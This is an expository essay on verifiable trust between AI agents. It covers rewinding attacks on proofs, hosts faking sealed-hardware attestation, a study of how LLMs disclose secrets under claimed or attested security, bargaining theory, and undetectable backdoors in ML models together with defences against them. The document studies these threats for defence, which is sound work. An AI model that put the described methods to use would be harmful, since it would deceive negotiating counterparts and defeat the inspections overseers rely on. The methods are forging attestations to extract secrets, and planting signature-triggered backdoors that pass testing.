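A prover who does not know *s* can prepare for one of the two replies but not both, so it fails half the time, and several rounds expose it. Either answer alone reveals nothing about *s*. But a verifier who can rewind the prover to the end of step 1 can get both answers, 6 and 60, divide 60 by 6 to find that *s* is 10, and then pose as the prover. Smart cards are vulnerable to this because someone who has the card can return it to an earlier state by cutting off its power.

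Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable zero-knowledge (extended abstract)*, call all previously known zero-knowledge proofs "trivially breakable" by such attacks and construct proofs that withstand them. These resettable proofs reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement, even if the verifier rewinds the prover as often as it likes and forces it to reuse the same random numbers. The main idea is that the verifier commits to its questions at the start, and the prover uses a secret key to compute its random numbers from that commitment. A verifier who rewinds the prover to ask a different question has to change the commitment. The prover then uses different random numbers, so the verifier can't combine the two answers to learn the secret.

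A spur could safely use such a proof to show that its file passes an agreed test. The conclusion is the same every time, so the host learns nothing new by repeating the proof. But a negotiator has to answer new questions, and the host wants to collect its honest answers. In *Resettably Secure Computation*, Goyal and Sahai (2009) extended protection against rewinding from proofs to every efficient two-party computation. Their definition of security allows the attacker to run the computation as many times as it wants with different inputs, and guarantees only that it learns nothing beyond the resulting outputs. They therefore call the setting "unsuitable" for Yao's millionaires' problem. One millionaire could find the other's wealth by repeating the comparison with different figures for his own, just as the buyer finds the reserve price.

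### A box that is not sealed

A dishonest host may not need to rewind anything. It can run a spur on an ordinary machine, tell the spur that it is in a sealed box, and record what the spur says. If dishonest hosts say this as often as honest ones do, hearing it gives the spur no evidence about whether its host is honest. A spur that thought there was a 70% chance its host was honest should still think so afterward.

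An attestation is harder to fake, but the spur receives it through the host, which might pass on a genuine report from a different machine. The usual precaution is for the spur to choose a fresh random number that the report must include, but this can fail for a mind that can be copied. The host can start one copy of the spur inside a real box and another outside it, both from the same state and with the same source of random numbers. Both copies then choose the same number, so the copy outside will also accept the report made for the copy inside. If the host can change the spur's memory, it can let the spur check a worthless report and then change the result from "invalid" to "valid".

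The original is in a better position to check, because it runs on a machine that the host does not control. It can verify the attestation, make the spur, and encrypt it so that only the attested box can decrypt it. If no unencrypted copy has ever left the original's machine, a spur that starts up remembering these steps has good reason to think it is in the box, because the host could not have started it anywhere else. This reasoning holds only if the hardware is secure and the spur's memory is real. For an agent based on a language model, the memory of these steps is usually text in its input, which a host that controls the input can forge.

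### How language models judge their surroundings

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how language models respond to evidence that they are running inside secure hardware. The setting is from an economic model in which agents for an inventor (the seller) and an investor (the buyer) negotiate inside such hardware, which deletes everything if they fail to agree. A seller's agent received a message from a buyer's agent asking for the full technical details of an invention, and had to decide what to reveal. Another model scored the reply from 0, for no proprietary details, to 1, for all of them.

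There were four conditions. Some agents learned from their instructions that they were not in secure hardware and that messages might leak. Others learned that they were in secure hardware, and had no means of checking. The rest received the same assurance and had to call a tool that verified the attestation, which reported success in one condition and failure in the other. With 10 models, 10 inventions and 5 repetitions, this made 2,000 runs. The average scores were:

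| Model | Told it was not sealed | Told it was sealed | Attestation passed | Attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
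| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| **All models** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

The unsupported claim raised disclosure by 47%, though any host can easily make it. A successful attestation added only 0.023 on average, because increases in some models were offset by decreases in others. Seven models disclosed more than they had on the claim alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much, while GPT-5.2, which had already revealed most of the details, hardly changed. The other three disclosed less, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash cut their disclosure by about 71%. All ten disclosed less after a failed attestation, and the overall average fell below that of agents who knew they had no protection. GPT-5.2 still revealed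 more after a failed attestation than Claude Opus 4.6 did in any condition.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect signs of danger but cannot reliably verify that they are safe. The first claim is well supported, because the passed and failed attestation conditions used identical instructions and differed only in the tool's result. The second is less certain. Adding the tool also added an instruction to consider its result, so a model may have responded partly to the reminder about security. After a successful attestation, at least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing, which could reflect trouble with the tool rather than distrust of its result.

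None of the agents was running in secure hardware, and the attestation results were invented. Bottazzi and Park argue that this does not undermine the experiment, because a model's only information about its surroundings comes from its input. They also had a practical reason for the simulation, since nobody outside real secure hardware could have read the replies to score them. But the models that shared more after a successful check were relying on protection that did not exist. The tool returned only a few lines of text stating that the attestation was valid, with no signature that the agent could have checked.

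The study also infers an agent's awareness of security from what it discloses. An agent may believe it is in a sealed box and still withhold details to get a better price, or it may reveal them in the open because it is eager to sell. The scores come from a single reply to one fixed message, and Claude Opus 4.6, which assigned them, was also one of the ten models judged.

Bottazzi and Park turned to this question after an earlier comparison surprised them. They had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, and let some of them negotiate in sealed talks whose contents would stay secret if no pact resulted. The players with sealed talks exchanged fewer messages, played more selfishly, and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more. They give no figures for this comparison. They suggest that the players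 did not recognise that they were protected. The later experiment supports this explanation only partly, because all ten models disclosed at least slightly more on average when told they were in a sealed box.

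## Does sealed negotiation lead to better agreements?

A buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, and once he has seen it, he no longer needs to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure paradox in 1962. For example, an investor has no reason to fund an invention that the inventor won't explain, but if she explains it, he may build it without her. Patents publish the idea, and a non-disclosure agreement only helps if the inventor can detect a breach and prove it in court. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many partnerships never formed because founders feared imitation.

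A sealed box that deletes everything unless the parties reach a deal removes this difficulty fairly well when the secret is the thing for sale, but it helps much less when the secret is how much somebody would pay.

### An invention for sale

Stephenson and colleagues model an inventor who wants to sell her invention to an investor. It is worth *V* with his backing, but she can realise only a fraction *a* of that alone. If she explains the whole invention, he can either pay her a price *P* and keep *V* − *P*, or take the idea without paying and keep all of *V*, leaving her with nothing. Taking it is better for him at any price above zero. She foresees this, so she explains nothing and gets *aV*. When *V* is 1 and *a* is 0.5, she gets 0.5, he gets 0, and half of the possible value is lost. Explaining only part of the invention doesn't help, because he can take that part in the same way.

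In the sealed version, AI agents act for both sides inside a trusted execution environment:

1. The inventor learns what her invention is worth.
2. Both sides decide whether to use the box. If either declines, they are back in the unprotected case.
3. The investor gives his agent a budget, and the inventor gives hers the invention.
4. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent. They bargain, and each accepts or walks away.
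5. If both accept, the box sends the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything.

The investor can no longer take the idea without paying. A deal creates (1 − *a*)*V* more than the inventor could make alone, and in the model, the agents split this gain equally. She therefore gets *aV* + (1 − *a*)*V*/2, or (1 + *a*)/2 of the value. When *a* is 0.5, she gets 0.75 of the value instead of 0.5, and he gets 0.25 instead of nothing.

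Neither side has to rely on a promise here, because the box carries out the exchange itself. If the investor also needed the inventor's help for the next five years, the investor would still have to rely on the inventor's promise to provide it.

The box does not guarantee an equal split. Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 and the inventor could make 0.4 alone. An equal split would set the price at 0.6. But if the investor gives his agent a budget of only 0.45, the agent cannot pay more, and the inventor still does better by accepting than by working alone. The budget works like the bet Schelling's house buyer shows the seller. However, the investor also loses every invention whose owner could make more than 0.45 alone. Stephenson and colleagues add that the inventor could respond by offering only part of the invention or by demanding to see the budget beforehand.

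They prefer full inspection to zero-knowledge proofs of particular properties because a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. In their example, a seller proves that something can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, and the buyer expects a forklift but receives an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, since learning that something is possible may help a rival work out how to do it.

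The model allows for agents that make mistakes. The most valuable invention is worth 1, and the investor's agent misses the right price by a random amount. If it offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses, so half of all deals fail. If it offers too much, the budget limits the loss. When the inventor's share is 60%, which means *a* is only 0.2, the investor still profits on average with errors of up to 0.4 without a budget limit and up to 0.6 with one. When *a* is 0.5, these limits on error fall to 0.25 and about 0.29, so the mechanism is much less robust when the inventor has a good alternative.

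### How valuable a secret can the box protect?

No secure hardware is perfect, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret over machines from different providers. Any *k* machines together can reconstruct it, and fewer than *k* learn nothing. Suppose that *k* providers conspire to steal a secret worth *V*. Someone detects each break-in with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the whole conspiracy escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Each conspirator then gains *V*/*k*. If anyone detects the theft, each loses a penalty *C*. Stealing does not pay if

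(1 − *p*)ᵏ × *V*/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) × *C*,

which means that the secret is safe if

*V* ≤ *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)*C* / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The paper gives a different inequality just before this limit, but the limit follows from the one used here. With three machines and a detection probability of 0.5, the conspirators escape detection one time in eight, and the limit is 3 × 7 × *C*, or 21*C*. With a single machine, it is only *C*. An inventor whose secret is worth more than the limit should disclose only as much of it as the limit allows.

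A more cautious estimate in the paper assumes five cloud providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret, and a 0.5% chance of detecting a single break-in. It also assumes that larger conspiracies are more conspicuous, which raises the chance of catching all three to 4.4%. The penalty for each provider is $7.5 billion, its share of all future profits from selling this kind of security. The limit is then about $1 billion, or about $340 million if three break-ins together are no more conspicuous than three separate ones.

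Both figures depend on assumptions that Stephenson and colleagues call "somewhat ad hoc." Some attacks on secure hardware leave no trace, and as *p* approaches zero, so does the limit. An outsider who breaks in with cheap equipment also has no cloud business to lose. Four of the paper's five authors list commercial affiliations: two with the investment firm Pantera Capital, one with the technology companies Teleport and Flashbots, and one with both the AI company Nous Research and the University of Chicago. These affiliations are a reason to want independent estimates of *p* and *C*, though they do not affect the algebra.

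### What a party gains by forgetting

The investor's agent has to forget an invention it rejects, and the inventor has to know that it will. *Conditional Recall*, by Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun, models credible forgetting as a move that the other players in a game can see. In one example, a spy sells a list of names. The buyers pay, check the list while they hold the spy in custody, and get their money back only after forgetting what they read. If they keep the list, they can make the spy forget it so he cannot sell it again.

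Forgetting can also replace a commitment about future prices. Suppose a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one unit each day and values it at the same amount on both days. The seller knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The goods can't be stored overnight.

If the seller remembers the first day, she infers from a purchase that the customer values the goods highly, and she raises the price. Customers foresee this, so some refuse a first-day price they would otherwise accept. In equilibrium, she charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second, she charges 0.6 to a customer who bought and 0.3 to one who did not. Only customers with values of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. So 40% of customers pay 0.9 in total, 30% pay 0.3 on the second day, and the rest pay nothing. The seller earns an average of 0.45 per customer. If she visibly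 forgets the customer overnight, she charges 0.5 on both days, half of all customers buy twice, and she earns an average of 0.5.

The seller's promise to ignore the past would not work on its own. If a customer refused to pay 0.5 on the first day, the seller would know that his value was below 0.5, and she would earn most by asking 0.25 on the second. A customer with a value of 0.6 who expected this would wait and gain 0.35, instead of buying on both days and gaining 0.2 in total.

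The game also shows that making one party more credible does not always lead to a better agreement for everyone. When the seller forgets, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25. The customer's loss is larger than the seller's gain, so their combined gain falls slightly.

In other games, forgetting protects the weaker side. *Conditional Recall* describes a mafia that frightens the business owners it will visit later by killing those who offer too little. If the mafia can see that all the owners forget the past, it cannot build a reputation, and it does best to accept low offers.

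### Tests with language models

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of letting buyers inspect information and then forget what they don't buy. In a simulated market, buyers' agents had questions to answer and money to spend, and sellers' agents offered passages from 725 research papers, each at a set price. A language model read the full passage for the buyer and decided whether to buy it, and the simulation erased whatever it rejected. For comparison, the researchers also ran the market with agents that saw only the paper and section titles before buying.

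The researchers generated each question from one passage, so they knew which passage held the answer. When the models could read passages before buying, Llama 2 bought only the right one 18% more often, GPT-4 17% and GPT-3.5 5%. Llama 2 improved largely because it stopped buying unnecessary passages alongside the right one. GPT-4, acting as judge, also rated the answers better for the same money when agents could inspect passages first. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about $50 of its simulated budget.

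The order of the offers biased all three models' choices. GPT-3.5 often bought two passages with the same content unless it was told to argue both sides first, and Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may well make better choices.

The experiment tested buyers' judgement, not the security of the box. The simulation removed rejected passages from the agent's memory without having to prove to distrustful sellers that it had done so. Sellers could not adjust prices to demand or write passages to mislead a reader.

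There is much less evidence on whether sealed talks help agents reach agreements. Bottazzi and Park first tried to measure this with an app that compared people's private profiles and revealed them only if two users matched, but the profiles varied too much to score consistently. They next tried Diplomacy games, in which sealed talks did not help.

Even a buyer who reads everything on offer may not know what the seller has left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example that can be put as a forecast. Suppose a buyer thinks a company has a 10% chance of failing. One fact raises this to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. The buyer's payoff is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happens. After reading only the first fact, the buyer expects it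 to improve the payoff by about 0.45. After reading both, the buyer expects an improvement of only 0.06. A seller whose reward depends on the buyer's own estimate therefore has a reason to withhold the second fact.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting others sell information about an offer while the buyer's agent is considering it. The agent can inspect these further offers, then offers of information about those, down to a fixed depth. It has to keep whatever it buys, because it may need the same information for a later choice. Suppose it learns that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy, and that boiling removes the toxins from legumes. If it used the fact about boiling only to assess the warning about legumes and then forgot it, it would choose rice instead of boiled legumes. They prove that an agent that does not yet know what it will be offered would prefer this procedure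 to any other that relies only on purchased information. They have also built a server that runs it.

### Why secrecy does not stop bluffing

Once the investor's agent has seen the invention, both sides know what it is worth. The model assumes that they also know *a*, the fraction of that value the inventor could realise alone. But the investor's agent can only examine the invention inside the box, and cannot check the inventor's prospects without the investor. If she convinced the investor that *a* was 0.8 when it was really 0.5, her share would rise from 0.75 to 0.9.

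In most price bargaining, each side keeps a secret of this kind. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have a private value between 0 and 1 for some goods, with every value equally likely. Their spurs enter a perfectly sealed box and each names a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise the box deletes everything.

Each side can get a better price by misstating its value. If the goods are worth 0.7 to the buyer and the seller asks for 0.5, a bid of 0.7 leads to a price of 0.6, but a bid of 0.55 leads to a price of 0.525. The buyer must weigh this saving against the risk that the seller asks for more than 0.55. In this auction's linear equilibrium, the buyer bids two thirds of their value plus 1/12, the seller asks for two thirds of theirs plus 1/4, and neither can do better given what the other does.

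A seller with a value of 0.5 then asks for 0.583, while a buyer with a value of 0.7 bids 0.55. They don't trade, although a deal would have created a gain of 0.2. In general, a buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

To find the average loss, let *d* be the buyer's value minus the seller's. For positive differences, its probability density is 1 − *d*. If the parties traded whenever *d* was positive, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or about 0.167. Because they trade only when *d* is at least 1/4, the integral starts at 1/4 and the average gain is 9/64, or about 0.141, which is 84% of the possible gain. They miss 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

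In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when the possible values overlap in this way, no auction or other procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if both sides take part voluntarily, act in their own interests and receive no outside subsidy. They also showed that for the uniform values in this example, no procedure yields an average gain of more than 9/64.

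The theorem applies to every procedure that relies only on what the parties say or do to reveal their values. It still applies if the talks are sealed or if spurs replace the people, because a bluff is no less profitable when hidden from outsiders, and a spur wants a good price as much as its original does. Training agents to negotiate well may make agreement rarer. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite an experiment in which an agent trained by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than an agent trained to imitate people did.

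### If a copy's true valuation could be verified

A spur carries its original's valuation into the box. If the program running the box could read that valuation reliably, the parties would not have to state it, and the theorem would no longer apply. This is easy for a simple agent that stores its price limit as a number, provided that the owner has not entered a false one. It is harder for an opaque mind, because even repeated runs may reveal only a fixed rule that the spur has adopted as a bluff, rather than what the original really wants.

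Suppose the box can do this for both sides, and they trade at the midpoint of their true values whenever a trade is worthwhile. The average total gain rises from 9/64 to the full 1/6. But some buyers would still rather keep their value secret. A buyer with a value of *v* gets *v*²/4 on average if the box verifies both values. In the auction, a buyer with a value above 1/4 gets (*v* − 1/4)²/2, and one with a lower value gets nothing:

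| Buyer's value | Average gain with sealed bids | Average gain with verified values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.250 |

Buyers with values above about 0.85 prefer the auction because they have the most to gain from understating how much they want the goods. By symmetry, sellers with values below about 0.15 also prefer it. If the verified procedure is optional, these parties may decline to use it.

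### When silence gives a party away

Staying away reveals something about a party. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this can force everyone to disclose. Suppose sellers have data of quality 1 to 10, with every level equally common. Each seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but cannot fake a proof. Buyers pay what they expect the data to be worth, so they first pay silent sellers the average, 5.5. Sellers with quality 6 or more then prefer to prove it. The average quality among silent sellers falls to 3, so those with quality 4 and 5 disclose too. The price paid to silent sellers drops to 2, then to 1.5, until only those with the worst data have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

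It can also expose the buyers who prefer the auction. Buyers with low values would prove them to get a lower price, so a seller would suspect that a buyer who offered no proof had a high value.

But unravelling requires that proof is easy to provide, that everyone knows the silent party could have provided it, and that at least some parties gain by revealing the truth about themselves. The last condition often fails in bargaining. Suppose the goods are worth 0 to the seller, and she makes a single final offer. If she knows nothing about the buyer, she asks for 0.5, and the buyer gains 0.125 on average. If the buyer proves that the goods are worth 0.7 to them, she asks for 0.7 and the buyer gains nothing. So no buyer has a reason to start disclosing exact values.

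Being able to prove one's value can even do harm. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that when the other side would use the proof to take the whole gain, a party can end up worse off in some equilibria than if it could prove nothing. In the example, the seller might assume that a buyer who stays silent has a value of 1, and ask for 1. Buyers then gain nothing whether or not they prove their value. They do better if they can prove only part of the truth. A one-bit box could show just that a buyer's value is below 0.5, and the seller would then offer a price of 0.25.

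A party may also stay silent because proving one fact would reveal another. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong or weak, or which of two places in country 2 is vulnerable. Inspectors who assess country 2's army would also discover the vulnerable place, and country 1 could then attack it. Without an inspection, country 1 would not risk attacking the wrong place.

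Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1, that war does 0.1 of damage to each side, and that country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that country 2 is strong. A weak country 2 would accept 0.1 of the territory, while a strong one would fight for anything less than 0.7. Country 1 does best by offering 0.1, which leads to war if country 2 is strong. A strong country 2 could avoid the war by proving its strength, but country 1 would then offer only 0.7, which is no better for country 2 than fighting, and could also attack the weak point that the proof revealed. So country 2 stays silent, and the war does 0.2 of damage in total.

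### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that a party disclose private information only if the other side has already bound itself not to misuse it. Each party submits a device, for example a program, that determines both its actions and what it discloses. The devices can respond to one another. If all are of the expected kind, they disclose the private information and carry out the agreed outcome. If one party submits anything else, the others disclose nothing to it and punish it. Country 2 could then admit inspectors on condition that country 1's device rules out an attack and accepts, say, 0.2 of the territory. Country 1 would get 0.2 and country 2 would get 0.8, compared with 0.1 and 0.7 from a war in which country 2 was strong.

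They prove a folk theorem, the usual name for a result that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. An achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if every party, whatever its private information, expects at least as much from it as it could secure if the others told it nothing and acted to keep its payoff as low as possible. For the buyer and seller, the worst either can do to the other is refuse to trade, which leaves the other with 0. Trading at the midpoint of their true values can therefore be an equilibrium. Even a buyer with a value of 1 would disclose it, because withholding it would lead to no deal rather than a sealed-bid auction.

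This result requires a great deal:

- Each party can prove its private information and cannot fake it.
- Each can recognise the other's device before revealing anything.
- The devices really control what the parties do, including punishments that they might later prefer not to carry out.
- The parties start with the same probabilities for each other's private information, and share a trustworthy source of randomness if the agreed outcome depends on chance.
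- They aim for the same one of the many possible outcomes.

Relying on recognising an exact device is as fragile as relying on exact copies in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt programs that simulate one another. With a small probability ε, each program now discloses its information as well as cooperating outright. A cheat can gain slightly from this, by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

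A party that shows its program may also reveal the private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate part of the code, or sending copies of the agents into a sealed box. The copies would read each other's full code, work out what the devices will do, and report only that to the originals. If a copy tried to pass on anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete everything inside it.

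DiGiovanni and Clifton call their theorem an ideal standard, and say that no current AI system or human institution has both the transparency and the ability to commit that it requires. If a commitment exists only in the weights of a trained network, another agent may be unable to recognise it unless the two agents' developers have coordinated in advance.

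## Can a disposition that appears only under certain conditions be ruled out?

A counterpart that cannot recognise a commitment in an agent's weights can still ask for a copy of the agent and test it. It could run the copy through thousands of versions of the exchange, restoring it to the same saved state each time, and count how often the copy cheats. These tests provide good evidence about ordinary situations, but almost none about a hidden disposition with a rare trigger.

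### What a clean record proves

Suppose the counterpart draws *n* situations at random from a large collection, and the copy keeps the agreement in all of them. If the agent would cheat in a fraction *f* of the collection, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 3/*n*, this is about 5%. So the counterpart can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent cheats in fewer than about 3/*n* of such situations. A thousand clean trials give a limit of 0.3%, and three million give a limit of one in a million. If each trial took a spur an hour, three million trials would take a total of 342 years, though many spurs could run them in parallel.

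This limit holds only for situations like those in the collection. Suppose the agent cheats whenever a message contains a particular string of 128 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such strings, so a trillion random trials have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of including the right one. But the string may be far more common in real exchanges than in tests, because anyone who knows it can send it. After the examination, the agent's owner could make an agent with a perfect record cheat at any time by putting the string in an ordinary-looking message.

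A hidden disposition that somebody has planted is called a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as an instruction, learned in training, to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the company has trained the model so that a tiny change to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's spot checks miss the backdoor because applications with such a change hardly ever occur by chance.

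### Why reading the code may not settle it

If a counterpart reads the agent's program instead of testing it, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it ever cheats. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The same limit applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written.

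No method can always tell whether an agent will cheat. Given any program *P*, we can write an agent that runs *P* and then cheats. This agent will cheat if and only if *P* finishes, so a method that could always tell whether an agent will cheat could also tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so Tennenholtz's program can always check whether its opponent is an exact copy. A method that may answer "don't know" can still prove that many particular programs are safe, as FairBot does when its search succeeds. The theorem also concerns programs with no limit on their time and memory, whereas a neural network that reads messages of limited length and performs a fixed number of steps has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle somebody could try them all.

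The obstacle for such a network is the time needed to check it. Deciding whether any input leads to a certain output is, in general, NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The problem may still be easy for the networks that people actually build, but someone who wants to hide a backdoor would have to produce a hard case on purpose, and cryptography provides ways to do this.

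### A trigger that only its maker can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The altered model treats part of each input as a possible digital signature on the rest, checks it with the trainer's public key, and activates the backdoor if the signature is valid.

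An examiner who reads the weights can learn the public key, but to find a triggering input they would have to forge a signature without the trainer's secret key. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help, because signatures on old messages do not let anyone sign new ones. A counterpart that kept the message that made an agent cheat could not use it to work out the next trigger.

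This result hides the trigger, but not necessarily its existence. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights, so a careful examiner may notice it and refuse the deal. However, the check would not prove bad faith, because an agent that handles signed offers and attestations has an honest reason to be able to check signatures.

Their other result holds even when the examiner can read everything, but they prove it only for two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, which means it adds up many randomly chosen cosine waves. The other has a single hidden layer of ReLUs, a basic type of artificial neuron. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. An examiner who has the weights, the data and those random numbers still can't efficiently tell whether the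 network contains a backdoor, unless they can solve mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard. However, anyone who sees one triggered input can make others, which is not true of the signature backdoor.

The paper leaves open whether a trainer could combine the advantages of both. It also does not extend the result about full inspection to large language models, let alone to emulated brains. A counterpart examining either kind of mind cannot assume that a backdoor would be undetectable, but it also cannot be sure of finding one.

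### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by some *n*. Let *n* be 100, and suppose that the program gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. A user who wants 37 + 45 picks a random number, say 62, and asks three other questions:

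1. What is 37 + 62? The answer is 99.
2. What is 45 − 62? The answer is −17, which counts as 83.
3. What is 99 + 83? The answer is 182, which counts as 82.

This is the right answer to the original question, which the user never asked, so a planted false answer to 37 + 45 would do no damage. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the result is right more than half the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

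The method works because the answer to one addition problem is related in a known way to the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model, so the results hold even if its maker designed it to be malicious. But someone has to know that the correct answers have one of these structures.

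Keeping a promise seldom has this form. When the right action is as simple as "send the file once the other file has arrived", the parties could use a three-line program and would not need to trust a mind. They need a mind for decisions that take judgement, such as whether a late delivery counts as a breach, and nobody knows how to link the right answer in one such case to the right answers in other cases chosen at random.

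A simpler defence, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse in the 2022 paper, is to average the model's answers to several copies of the input, each with random noise added. A trigger that depends on a tiny change then has little effect on the average. But the defender needs to know how large the change might be. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger change or, as the later paper points out, corrupt the model's answers to all nearby inputs.

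The counterpart could also demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. To rule out backdoors hidden in the random numbers used in training, the counterpart would have to supply those numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer. The 2022 paper notes that such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself, and that they do not help a customer who relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power.

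Gietelink Oldenziel's note *Proof of Collusion* suggests that the counterpart could retrain the agent under encryption, using a general procedure of its choosing, to remove any backdoor without learning how the agent works. But retraining may fail to remove the backdoor. Networks usually learn through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Retraining under encryption would also be extremely slow, since even running a small language model that way takes minutes. And the agent's owner would need some assurance that the counterpart was not using the training to plant its own backdoor.

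### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An examiner who has to search a whole mind for an unknown trigger has a harder task than a guard who only has to judge the message that has just arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the guard's task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a probability distribution over its inputs.
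2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger and agrees with the original on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers to other random inputs. The random choice in step 2 is essential because attackers who could choose their own trigger could make the two cases look exactly alike.

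With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by relearning the function. It samples inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses these examples to predict the answer to the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender raises the alarm. The predictions reflect the function's normal behaviour because the trigger is so rare that it almost never appears in a sample.

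How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the functions the attacker can choose from, which is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that, given enough votes, the defender's error rate is at most about 15*d*ε, where *d* is the VC dimension. With a *d* of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the defender is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. With an ε of one in ten thousand, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to recognise as abnormal when it arrives, even though it is harder to find in advance by random testing.

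In practice, the defender also has to finish in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever an efficient method can learn that kind of function from examples. If certain cryptographic tools exist, it is impossible for the class of all circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the altered function so thoroughly that the defender does hardly better than chance, even when given the function's full description and the trigger.

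A guard can also defend without learning, by checking how a model reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. To change the answer for one rare input and almost no others, an attacker generally has to put that input at the end of an unusually long branch. When inputs are uniformly random, a guard can therefore check for tampering by counting the tests the tree applied. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar methods for neural networks, but they have few examples so far.

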